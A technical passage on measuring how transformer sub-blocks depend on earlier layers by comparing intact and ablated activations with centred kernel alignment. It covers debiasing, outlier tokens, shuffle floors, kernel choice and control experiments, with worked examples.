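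Removing everything upstream moves the sub-block's input far from the inputs it saw in training, much farther than removing a single layer's write does. A low score after the larger removal could therefore mean that the sub-block needed the missing information, or that it was working on an input unlike those it was trained on.

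## Comparing the two runs with centred kernel alignment

$X$ is a sub-block's activation matrix in the intact run, and $Y$ is its activation matrix in the ablated run. Each has $n$ rows, one per token in the same order, and $p$ columns, one per coordinate of the activation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity between each pair of tokens within $X$, does the same within $Y$, and measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied CKA, which came from earlier work on kernel methods, to neural networks, where it is now one of the most common measures of similarity.

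### From activations to a score

The calculation starts by centring the columns, and from here on $X$ and $Y$ stand for the centred matrices. Multiplying each by its own transpose gives two $n \times n$ Gram matrices,

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top.$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the rows for tokens $i$ and $j$. It is positive when the two tokens differ from the average in similar directions and negative when they differ in opposite directions. $K$ therefore describes how the tokens are arranged relative to one another in the intact run, and $L$ does the same for the ablated run.

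To compare the two arrangements, one multiplies matching entries of $K$ and $L$ and adds up the results. Apart from a constant factor, this is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\|Y^\top X\|_F^2.$$

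Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second form gives the same number from the columns instead of the rows, by summing the squared covariances between every ablated coordinate and every intact coordinate.

HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the values that each matrix gives when compared with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

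This is called linear CKA because it measures similarity between tokens with a plain dot product. It equals the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $L$ when each is flattened into a vector.

The right-hand form is usually the better one to compute because it needs only $p \times p$ matrices, which a program can build up one token at a time. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each of these has about 17 million entries, while each Gram matrix would have 10 billion.

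### What the score ignores

Three kinds of change to the activations do not affect linear CKA. Rotating or reflecting them all together preserves the dot products between tokens. Multiplying them all by the same number has no effect because the factor cancels in the division. Adding the same vector to every token's activation has no effect because centring removes it.

The CKA score stays the same only if the changes are uniform. It changes if normalisation shrinks some tokens more than others, or if only some of the tokens shift. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite work by Davari and colleagues in which shifts of this kind changed CKA scores almost arbitrarily without changing the network's behaviour.

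CKA is also sensitive to most invertible linear maps, such as one that stretches a single coordinate. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, is unaffected by any of them. This invariance has some appeal because a later layer could undo any such map with different weights. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property gives the same result for every full-rank set of activations once the width reaches the number of examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 4,000 tokens, CCA therefore couldn't distinguish the two runs if both had full-rank activations.

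A small example shows what these properties mean for an ablation. Take four tokens and two features that are already centred and uncorrelated:

$$u = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad v = (1, -1, 1, -1).$$

| Intact | Ablated | Effect of the ablation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[u, v]$ | $[u, 0]$ | $v$ is lost | 0.707 |
| $[10u, v]$ | $[10u, 0]$ | $v$ is lost | 0.99995 |
| $[u, v]$ | $[u, v/10]$ | $v$ shrinks tenfold | 0.714 |
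| $[u, v]$ | $[u, -v]$ | $v$ is reversed | 1 |

For the first row, $u$ and $v$ each have squared length 4. $Y^\top X$ has a single nonzero entry, 4, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \times 4$, or about 22.6, which gives 0.707. The third row is an invertible linear map, and CCA would score it as 1.

In the second row the ablation destroys $v$ just as completely as in the first, but the score barely moves because $u$ has a hundred times the variance. In general, if the lost feature held a fraction $f$ of the total variance and the surviving feature held the rest, then

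$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1 - f}{\sqrt{(1-f)^2 + f^2}}.$$

Removing one of the two features gives a CKA of 0.95 if that feature held a quarter of the variance, and 0.994 if it held a tenth. CKA can therefore stay close to 1 even when half the features are gone. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, describe the limiting case. When one direction holds nearly all the variance in each matrix, CKA reduces to the squared alignment of those two directions. Trained networks often have a few dominant directions.

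#### Both runs share one coordinate system

The last row of the table gives a perfect score although the second feature has the wrong sign for every token. Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to ignore such reversals, because they wanted to compare separately trained networks. Coordinate 5 in one network has no particular relation to coordinate 5 in another, so a useful measure should not change when the features are rotated. They trained ten small image classifiers from different random starts and used each measure to match layers between them. Linear CKA matched 99.3% of layers correctly, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the CCA methods.

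The intact and ablated runs use the same weights, so coordinate 5 has the same role in both. Later layers read fixed directions of the residual stream and cannot adjust to a rotation. A later MLP that responds to $v$ would respond to the wrong tokens after the reversal. CKA also stays at 1 if an ablation shrinks a sub-block's write to a tenth of its length for every token. Among measures that compare $X$ with $Y$ directly, relative change detects changes in both direction and length, while cosine similarity detects only changes in direction.

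When CKA is calculated exactly, identical matrices score 1, so a lower score means that the ablation altered the activations. CKA can still miss a change, because a score of 1 means only that the tokens kept the same arrangement up to rotation, reflection, scale and shift. Ignoring scale sometimes helps here, because normalisation alone can change the overall size of the output.

### The sub-block's write or the stream after it

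An experimenter can record a sub-block's write or the residual stream after the model has added the write to it. Under input ablation, these can give very different scores. For an MLP the two options are

$$\text{write: } m_l \text{ against } \tilde m_l, \qquad \text{stream: } r_l + a_l + m_l \text{ against } r_l + a_l + \tilde m_l,$$

where $\tilde m_l$ is now the write from the ablated run, whatever the replacement value. In the second comparison, both matrices contain $r_l + a_l$, which the ablation never touched. That shared part agrees with itself perfectly and pulls the score towards 1.

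The four tokens show how strong this effect is. Let $w = (1, -1, -1, 1)$, which is uncorrelated with both $u$ and $v$. Suppose the stream carries $s\,w$ in one coordinate, where $s$ sets its size, and the sub-block writes into another. It writes $u$ in the intact run and $v$ in the ablated run. The two writes have nothing in common, so their CKA is 0. After the addition, the comparison is $[s\,w, u]$ against $[s\,w, v]$, and the score is

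$$\frac{s^4}{s^4 + 1}.$$

The score is 0.5 when the stream's feature is the same size as the write, 0.94 when it is twice the size, and 0.9999 when it is ten times the size. In deep models the stream is often many times larger than a single write, although only the part of the stream that varies between tokens affects the score.

Studies of intact networks show the same influence of shared content. In a 62-layer image network with residual connections, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded after the residual additions were similar across layers, while activations inside the blocks were not. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same alternating pattern in their own image networks. Kornblith and colleagues also used linear CKA to match sub-blocks between ten translation transformers trained from different random starts. They found the right counterpart 86.0% of the time from the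 module outputs, but 73.6% of the time from the stream after the addition. This fits the idea that a shared stream makes neighbouring sub-blocks harder to tell apart.

Similarity can even rise at one site and fall at the other. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, studied models that mix ordinary attention layers with recurrent ones, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. They used a variant of CKA to compare a model's activations on a sentence and on its translation. In all five hybrid models, the similarity of the stream jumped most abruptly around the first ordinary attention layer. The similarity of the attention module's write alone rose sharply at that layer in three models and fell sharply in the other two.

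Recording the write is the better default, because the question is how the sub-block responds to losing part of its input. The stream after the addition is useful for measuring how much the altered write changes the next sub-block's input. Under skip ablation, the stream is harder to interpret because it has also lost $r_l$, so the score can be low even when the MLP's write has hardly changed.

You can also record activations inside the module, for example at an MLP's hidden units before the output matrix projects them back to the stream. That matrix stretches some directions and removes others, so the score will usually differ from the score for the write, which is what the rest of the network receives.

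### Tokens or sequence averages as rows

The most direct choice is to give each token its own row in the activation matrix. *Unraveling Syntax* does this by running each sequence separately, stacking the results into one matrix per module, and centring the columns once over the whole matrix. Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences for their transformer comparison and left out the end-of-sentence markers. Padding tokens should also be left out, as should the first token of each text, because its activation vector has an unusual length.

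The alternative is to average the activations over each text and use one row per text, but this can hide the kind of change that the ablation is meant to detect. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 of the example come from one text and tokens 3 and 4 from another. Within each text, $v$ is 1 for one token and −1 for the other, so it averages to zero. The averages of $[u, v]$ and $[u, 0]$ are then identical, so comparing them cannot reveal the loss of $v$. Similarly, an attention head that distinguishes subjects from objects within a sentence could lose that ability entirely without much effect on the sentence averages.

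Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, show how much the choice of rows can matter. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and used CKA to compare its activations with an image model's embeddings of the pictures. The score rose as they averaged over more of the generated tokens, and ended higher than any single token's score. Averaging over the prompt tokens brought no such gain, and scored 0.184 compared with 0.410 for the generated text. They also warn that averaging is a confounder when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Averages suited their study because it was about the meaning of whole captions. A sub-block computes at each token, so tokens are the natural rows for measuring its dependence on earlier layers.

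When each row is a token, the rows are not independent, because tokens from the same text share a context. Ten thousand tokens from twenty texts therefore provide less information than ten thousand tokens from a thousand texts. Error bars should come from resampling whole texts rather than individual tokens, and the write-up should report the number of texts and the number of tokens.

### Sample size, width and debiasing

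The formula above is biased upwards when there are few tokens relative to the width. The extreme case is two tokens. Centring makes their rows exact opposites in each run, so CKA is 1 whatever the sub-block computed (provided the two tokens differ at all). Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation, due to Smilde and colleagues, for the score between two unrelated random matrices. When both have width $p$ it simplifies to

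$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}.$$

At a width of 4,096, unrelated activations would score about 0.80 with 1,000 tokens, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates, so their chance level is usually lower, but it follows the same pattern. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level grows roughly in proportion to width divided by sample size, and that the inflation persists when the two sets of activations share a real signal. In an ablation, this bias makes sub-blocks look less dependent on earlier layers than they are, because a sub-block could still score about 0.8 with 1,000 tokens even if the ablation had completely destroyed its arrangement of the tokens.

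The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry compares a token with itself, so it is positive in both runs even when the runs have nothing else in common. Nguyen and colleagues use an estimator of HSIC, derived by Song and colleagues, that sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the centring to match. For a linear kernel and centred columns it reduces to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 - \frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i \alpha_i\beta_i + \frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\sum_i\beta_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right],$$

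where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the squared lengths of token $i$'s rows in $X$ and $Y$. Using $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA. It requires at least four tokens and adds almost nothing to the cost, since the only new ingredients are the row lengths.

Debiased CKA runs from −1 to 1, so scores slightly below zero are normal for unrelated activations and should not be rounded up to zero. With very few tokens, debiased and standard CKA can differ a lot. In the four-token example, the debiased score for $[u, v]$ against $[u, 0]$ is 0.5 instead of 0.707, and for $u$ alone against $v$ alone it is −0.5 instead of 0. Four tokens are far too few for a real measurement, but these scores are useful for checking that code implements the formula correctly.

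Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on random matrices with 1,024 rows, widening one matrix from 10 to 250,000 columns. The biased score rose with the width, while the debiased score stayed near zero. They then compared image networks with human brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly lowered the biased score, but the debiased score dropped to zero. With plenty of data the choice of score matters less, but debiasing does no harm. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 examples at widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and its debiased scores for shuffled pairs were at most 0.00054.

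"Debiased" does not mean unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Each HSIC term can have one, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. They analyse an unnormalised alternative that does have an unbiased estimator,

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K, K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L, L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L),$$

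and show that its error shrinks with more data at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. This distance would register a sub-block's write shrinking to a tenth of its length, which CKA misses. It would still give a perfect result, zero, when $v$ turns into $-v$, because the Gram matrices are the same. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that it is better in general.

A further correction applies to studies that record only some of a network's units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives the bias that arises when the recorded units are a sample of a larger population, and points out that this bias also affects the numerator when the same units appear in both matrices. An experimenter who records every coordinate of a transformer's write has no missing units, and so needs to correct only for the sample of tokens.

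### Minibatches and kernels

When the activations do not fit in memory, the experimenter can process them in batches. Nguyen and colleagues compute the three $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ terms for each batch, average each term over the batches, and then take the ratio. They prove that this converges to the value for the whole dataset. They used batches of 256 examples. *Objectives Matter* (2023), a study of vision transformers, used batches of 32 and found no noticeable difference for sizes up to 1,024.

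Batching works only with the debiased terms. By the approximation above, the biased formula applied to batches of 32 tokens at a width of 4,096 would give unrelated activations a score of about 0.99, and averaging more batches would not lower the score. Each batch also needs to mix tokens from many texts. If each batch is a single text, centring removes every difference between texts, and the result describes only how the sub-block arranges tokens within a text. For linear CKA, the experimenter can avoid batching by accumulating the $p \times p$ matrices.

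The remaining choice is the kernel, the function that measures how similar two tokens are. The main alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is token $i$'s activation vector. The bandwidth $h$ sets how close two tokens must be to count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between examples, and got results close to linear CKA in most of their experiments. In the layer-matching test on image networks, fractions of 0.4 and 0.8 did as well as the linear kernel, while 0.2 lowered the accuracy to 80.6%. The kernel made more difference in the transformers. After the residual addition, where linear CKA matched 73.6% of sub-blocks, an RBF kernel with a fraction of 0.4 matched 98.1%.

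A narrow RBF kernel can pick up changes that linear CKA misses when one feature is much larger than the rest. For $[10u, v]$ against $[10u, 0]$, the median distance between tokens is 20. With bandwidth $h = 4$, a fifth of that, the score is 0.996, still close to the linear value. With $h = 1$ it falls to 0.68, because tokens that differ only in $v$ now count as clearly distinct in the intact run and identical in the ablated one. The same ablation can therefore look negligible or severe depending on the bandwidth. Linear CKA has no bandwidth to choose and takes less compute, so it is the better main score. An RBF score is a useful second check if the experimenter fixes the bandwidth before looking at the results.

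## What a high or low score shows, and the controls it needs

A high CKA score shows that the arrangement of tokens in a sub-block's output stayed largely the same when the upstream contribution was removed, and a low score shows that it changed. The score doesn't show why. For example, a score of 0.95 could come from an MLP that uses nothing the earlier layers wrote, or from one that uses all of it but writes one very large feature that the ablation leaves intact. The table lists the main explanations for high and low scores, with a control for each explanation.

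| Score | Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The sub-block does not read the removed part | Average out the kept write instead, and leave the upstream contribution in | The output hardly varies between tokens |
| High | The kept write carries the same information | The same edit | The output keeps much of its arrangement |
| High | A few large directions or tokens dominate | Drop outlier tokens, then the leading principal components | The score falls |
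| High | Token identity or position fixes the arrangement | Shuffle rows among tokens with the same identity or position | The score hardly changes |
| High | Any weights would give this score | Randomise the sub-block's weights | The score hardly changes |
| Low | The sub-block needed the information | Remove a random component of equal length | The random removal does much less damage |
| Low | The normalised input left its usual range | Scale the upstream contribution down in steps | The score falls only near the end |
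| Low | A few tokens moved a long way | Drop outlier tokens | The score rises |
| Low | The sample was too small | Repeat on other texts | The scores vary widely |

The opposite edit in the top two rows replaces the kept write with its mean and leaves the upstream contribution alone. Suppose both parts contain the same feature $v$ and the MLP adds them up. It writes $2v$ in the intact run and $v$ in the ablated run, and CKA is 1 because it is unaffected by the factor of two. CKA is also 1 under the opposite edit, so the MLP reads both sources and either is enough. If the MLP read only the kept write, the opposite edit would leave it writing almost the same vector for every token, apart from small differences in the normalisation scale. CKA can return a plausible number from very little variation, so it helps to check how much the output still varies before computing this second score.

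### Changes in the score without changes in function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy of itself in which they had shifted some of the points by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

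$S$ is the set of points on one side of the split, $\rho$ is the fraction of all points that are in $S$, $\bar x_S$ is the average of the points in $S$, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points. PR is the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of directions along which the activations vary, based on the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components. It is 1 when all the variance is along one direction and 100 when the variance is split equally among 100 directions.

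The result covers the case where only one token moves. With 10,000 tokens, a participation ratio of 100 and a moved token of average length, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 tokens are unchanged. The shift also need not matter to the network, because a later layer whose weights are orthogonal to the shift would compute the same output with or without it.

In one experiment on an image classifier, some of the activations in the last hidden layer were shifted in a direction that left the classes just as easy to separate. CKA fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, the classifier was retrained to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. This could make the map of scores resemble a Christmas tree. Pushing every pair of layers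 towards similarity changed the classifier's accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and pushing them all towards dissimilarity changed it to 85.4%.

In language models too, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that models trained to have low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs. The gradients of the prediction loss at each layer also had high CKA between models, which the paper takes as a sign that the models had learned to meet the low-CKA objective without becoming meaningfully different.

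An ablation could also add something irrelevant. If the intact sub-block writes a feature $u$ and the ablated one writes $u$ together with an unrelated feature $s$ times as large, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^4}},$$

which is 0.24 for $s = 2$, although $u$ is still there in full. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the same effect for random noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling a low CKA value "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how samples relate to one another. A few outliers or an extra feature could be responsible.

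Function can also change with little effect on the CKA score. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues, who deleted low-variance principal components from a network's activations. Classifiers trained on the activations became much less accurate, but the CKA score barely changed. Davari and colleagues also compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels and one not trained at all. The early layers had high CKA similarity, although their filters looked completely different.

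In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 language models on the same queries with and without system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message, and used CKA to compare the activations. A simple classifier could identify which category of prompt the model had received at every layer, including the many layers where CKA hardly changed. Two sets of activations can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ in ways that another part of the network could use. CKA also doesn't identify which features the two sets share, as *Unraveling Syntax* notes.

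The most dramatic cases came from deliberate manipulation, which is less of a concern here because nobody trains a sub-block to distort the comparison between its intact and ablated runs. Davari and colleagues also say that some of the troublesome transformations need not arise in many applications. Outliers are a more serious reason to distrust an ablation score, because language models produce them without deliberate manipulation.

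### Dominant directions and outlier tokens

The idea that one direction can control a CKA score comes from work on image networks. Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of neighbouring layers with near-identical scores, visible as bright blocks on a map of the network. Within a block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. The blocks almost vanished when the researchers removed that component from the activations. The high scores therefore reflected one shared direction and gave little information about what else those layers computed.

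Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the leading component to a small group of images. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start. The images' projections on the component were sometimes orders of magnitude above the median. Removing the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the block structure in all three networks tested, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.

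The extent of the problem varies between language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B reached only 30 to 40. Where activations in the middle layers were very large, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas models without such activations needed hundreds of components. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that CKA between neighbouring layers in two Llama 2 chat models closely followed the top three principal components, but the link disappeared when the top ten were included.

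The largest activations often belong to the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found that both the position and the special marker that many models put at the start of a text cause this. When the marker was moved to the sixteenth place, it kept its unusual activations, and whichever token came first had them too. An experimenter who packs several texts into one sequence should therefore exclude from the score both the first position and every start marker. According to *OrthoRank* (2025), these activations sit in a few fixed coordinates, and the residual connection carries them from layer to layer. So they are likely to affect a score computed on the residual stream more than a score computed on what most sub-blocks write to it.

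A rough calculation shows how much the first token of each text can distort the score. The calculation uses 10,000 tokens from 100 texts. Ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. The first token of each text has a vector of length 10 that points in a direction the others do not use.

| First tokens | The other 9,900 tokens | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Large in both runs | Unrelated in the two runs | 0.99 |
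| Large in the intact run only | Unchanged by the ablation | 0.10 |

One per cent of the tokens can therefore give a sub-block a near-perfect score when the ablation has scrambled its output, or a very poor score when the ablation has barely changed it. Debiasing can correct for a single isolated outlier, but it does not help here because these hundred tokens resemble one another.

After removing the outlier tokens, the experimenter computes the leading principal components of the intact matrix, projects the first one, three and ten of them out of both matrices, and recomputes the score each time. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method to compare GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text. It ranked the coordinates by variance in the clean run and dropped the top five from both matrices. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends dividing each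 coordinate by its standard deviation instead, after finding that between one and five coordinates drove the similarity between tokens in several language models without driving the models' behaviour. The drawback of this standardising is that, after an ablation, it scales a coordinate that has almost stopped varying back up to full size, along with its rounding error.

Removing components can also leave nothing to compare. In the four-token example, the ablation turned $[10u, v]$ into $[10u, 0]$ and CKA was 0.99995. Projecting out the first component deletes $u$, which leaves $v$ in the intact run and zeros in the ablated run, so CKA is undefined. The ablation removed $v$ completely, but only the remaining variance shows this. The write-up should therefore report the variance left in each run alongside the score. That variance will also show whether the ablated run has gained a large new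 direction, because a projection based on the intact run will not have removed it.

### Floors from shuffled rows

Shuffling the rows of one matrix pairs each token's intact activation with some other token's ablated activation. Whatever score remains is the floor, the value that CKA gives when the pairing carries no information. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average over all shuffles of $n$ rows:

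$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}.$$

This replaces the width in the earlier approximation with the effective number of directions. If both runs have a participation ratio of 100, the floor is 0.10 with 1,000 tokens and 0.01 with 10,000. For debiased CKA, the average is exactly zero, and scores typically differ from it by about $1.4/n$.

Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to their activations raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased score. The formula also explains this odd result, because noise spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the participation ratio and therefore the floor.

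A shuffle cannot detect a dominant direction. When one direction holds nearly all the variance, the participation ratio is close to 1 and the floor is at its lowest, about 0.0001 with 10,000 tokens. A score of 0.99 then looks far above chance, even though it may depend on a single feature.

Gröger and colleagues turn the floor into a calibrated score. They shuffle 200 times, take a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated activations exceed at most 5% of the time, and compute

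$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

Rescaling the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1 turns an observed score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 into (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. If an experimenter picks the highest-scoring of 64 sub-blocks, for example, its score should be compared with the maximum of 64 chance scores. For each shuffle, the experimenter therefore has to apply the same new order to all 64 sub-blocks before taking the maximum.

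Calibration can also cause problems. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the best score over all pairs of layers in the LLaMA-1 family, its correlation with model size changed from 0.68 to −0.85. The floor grows with the participation ratio, so subtracting it penalises layers that use more directions. Debiased CKA has a floor of zero for every sub-block, so it is a safer basis for ranking them, and the shuffle is then mainly a check on the code.

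A score above the shuffle floor is also a very weak result. The kept write is present in both runs, so almost any sub-block that reads it at all will score significantly above chance. Such a score shows that the arrangement was not completely lost, but a small p-value doesn't measure how much of it survived.

#### Shuffles that keep identity or position

A stricter version shuffles rows only among tokens that share a property. In the four-token example, suppose $u$ encodes which word a token is and $v$ encodes the sense in which the text uses it. The ablation removes $v$ and leaves a score of 0.707. Only word identity survives, so tokens that are the same word have identical ablated rows, and swapping those rows leaves the score at 0.707. If the score had dropped after the swap, some of the surviving arrangement must have depended on context.

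The same idea can isolate the effect of position. The experimenter cuts the texts to equal length and swaps whole texts, so that each token is paired with the token at the same position in another text. Any score that remains above the ordinary floor comes from position alone. Swapping whole texts also keeps each text's tokens together, which matters because Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail for grouped samples unless the shuffle preserves the grouping.

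*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) prevents shared tokens from causing a high CKA score by stating the same abstract rule in two vocabularies that have no tokens in common. It applies CKA to the activations at the last position of each prompt. An ablation study could use the same control by comparing the intact run on one vocabulary with the ablated run on the other, but only for tasks simple enough to rewrite in a second vocabulary.

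### Untrained weights

A high score may reflect the sub-block's input more than anything it learned. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), blocks of a randomly initialised GPT-2 Small scored 0.98 against blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large, before any training to make them alike. The paper used ordinary CKA on batches of 256 examples. It attributes the score to the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which debiasing removes, so part of the apparent similarity here is small-sample bias.

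The usual control is to run the same experiment on an untrained model of the same shape. But the residual stream in an untrained model has not grown as it does in a trained one. In an ablation, the kept write may therefore make up a much larger share of each sub-block's input, and removing the rest may matter less for that reason alone. The experimenter should at least report the lengths of the kept and removed parts in both models.

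A closer comparison randomises only the sub-block under test, for instance by shuffling the entries within each of its weight matrices, and leaves the rest of the trained model unchanged. The sub-block then receives the same intact and ablated inputs as before. A random linear map into many dimensions roughly preserves the dot products between its inputs, so if the sub-block is nearly linear, its score will be close to the CKA between the two sets of inputs. This is the baseline for a module that responds equally to the kept write and the upstream contribution. If the trained sub-block scores well above this baseline, its weights respond more strongly to the kept write than to the upstream contribution, and a score well below it indicates the reverse.

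### Controls for a low score

Any large enough edit will disturb a sub-block, so the experimenter checks whether the content of the removed part mattered by removing something else of the same size and comparing the disturbance. For a single layer's write $w$, this control subtracts a vector that has the same length as $w$ at each token but points in a random direction. The experimenter repeats the test with several random draws.

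Chan and colleagues used a control of this kind on input text. One of their methods chose replacement tokens to do as much harm as possible, so they also tried random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens disturbed GPT-2's activations more than the random ones did. The comparison separated the effect of which tokens went in from the effect of how many changed.

However, a direction drawn uniformly from thousands of dimensions is a weak control. It lies mostly along dimensions where the sub-block's inputs vary little, and the sub-block may be unusually insensitive or unusually sensitive to changes there. A fairer control uses random directions that match how the real residual stream varies, for example by randomly combining its principal components, with each weighted by how much the stream varies along it.

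Removing everything upstream requires a different version of this control. If the upstream contribution has length 100, subtracting a random vector of length 100 leaves that contribution in the input and makes the whole about 1.4 times longer. The experimenter can instead replace the upstream contribution with one fixed random vector of the same length. This removes the upstream information but leaves the remaining write with its usual share of the input after normalisation. In the earlier example of a unit that saturated because normalisation had enlarged its input, this replacement brings the score back to 1. In a real sub-block, the random vector's direction is still artificial, so the score could stay low for several reasons. If the score does recover, that is good evidence that rescaling caused the low score.

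#### Scaling the upstream contribution in steps

The experimenter can also remove the upstream contribution gradually. Let $k$ be the kept write, $q$ the upstream contribution and $c$ its replacement value. The sub-block reads

$$k + \lambda q + (1 - \lambda)c,$$

with $\lambda$ running from 1 (intact) down to 0 (ablated). The table applies this, with zero as the replacement, to two examples from earlier sections. In one, the sub-block writes $[u, v]$ and gets $v$ from upstream. The other is the saturating unit, which needs nothing from upstream.

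| $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ comes from upstream | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Saturating unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The intermediate steps can distinguish the two cases, although both end at 0.71 under full ablation. With three quarters of the upstream contribution still in place, the input is close to normal, so an unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain a fall in the score at that stage. A later fall could come from either an unfamiliar input or missing information. For example, if $v$ had been ten times larger than $u$, the score would still be 0.99 at $\lambda = 0.25$ and then fall to 0.01, and the cause would be missing information. The fixed random vector can help to decide between these two explanations.

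The curve is always flat at the start. Usama and Chang prove that for a small change to the activations, the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts the drop to a quarter. A plateau near $\lambda = 1$ is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), for example, pruned one layer of a transformer at a time and plotted CKA between the original and altered activations. The scores stayed high until about 40% of the layer's connections were gone, then fell at different rates in different layers. The model's task performance held up over much the same range, which is better evidence of robustness than the plateau.

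### Repeating over texts

A single score from one set of texts has no error bar, and a low value may be due to the choice of texts. The amount of data needed depends on the kernel. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable with about 10,000 images, whereas CKA with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000. Those images were separate examples, so 10,000 tokens are probably not enough unless they come from many texts.

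The standard bootstrap, which resamples texts with replacement, reintroduces bias into debiased CKA. Some texts appear more than once in a resample, and the similarities between their duplicate tokens lie off the diagonal of the similarity matrix, where debiasing does not remove them. If each row is a separate text, a resample of $n$ rows contains on average about $n$ of these off-diagonal entries, as many as there are on the diagonal, so the bootstrap restores roughly the bias that the estimator removed. Splitting the texts into separate groups and computing one score per group avoids this. So does repeatedly drawing half of the texts without replacement and adjusting the interval for the smaller sample.

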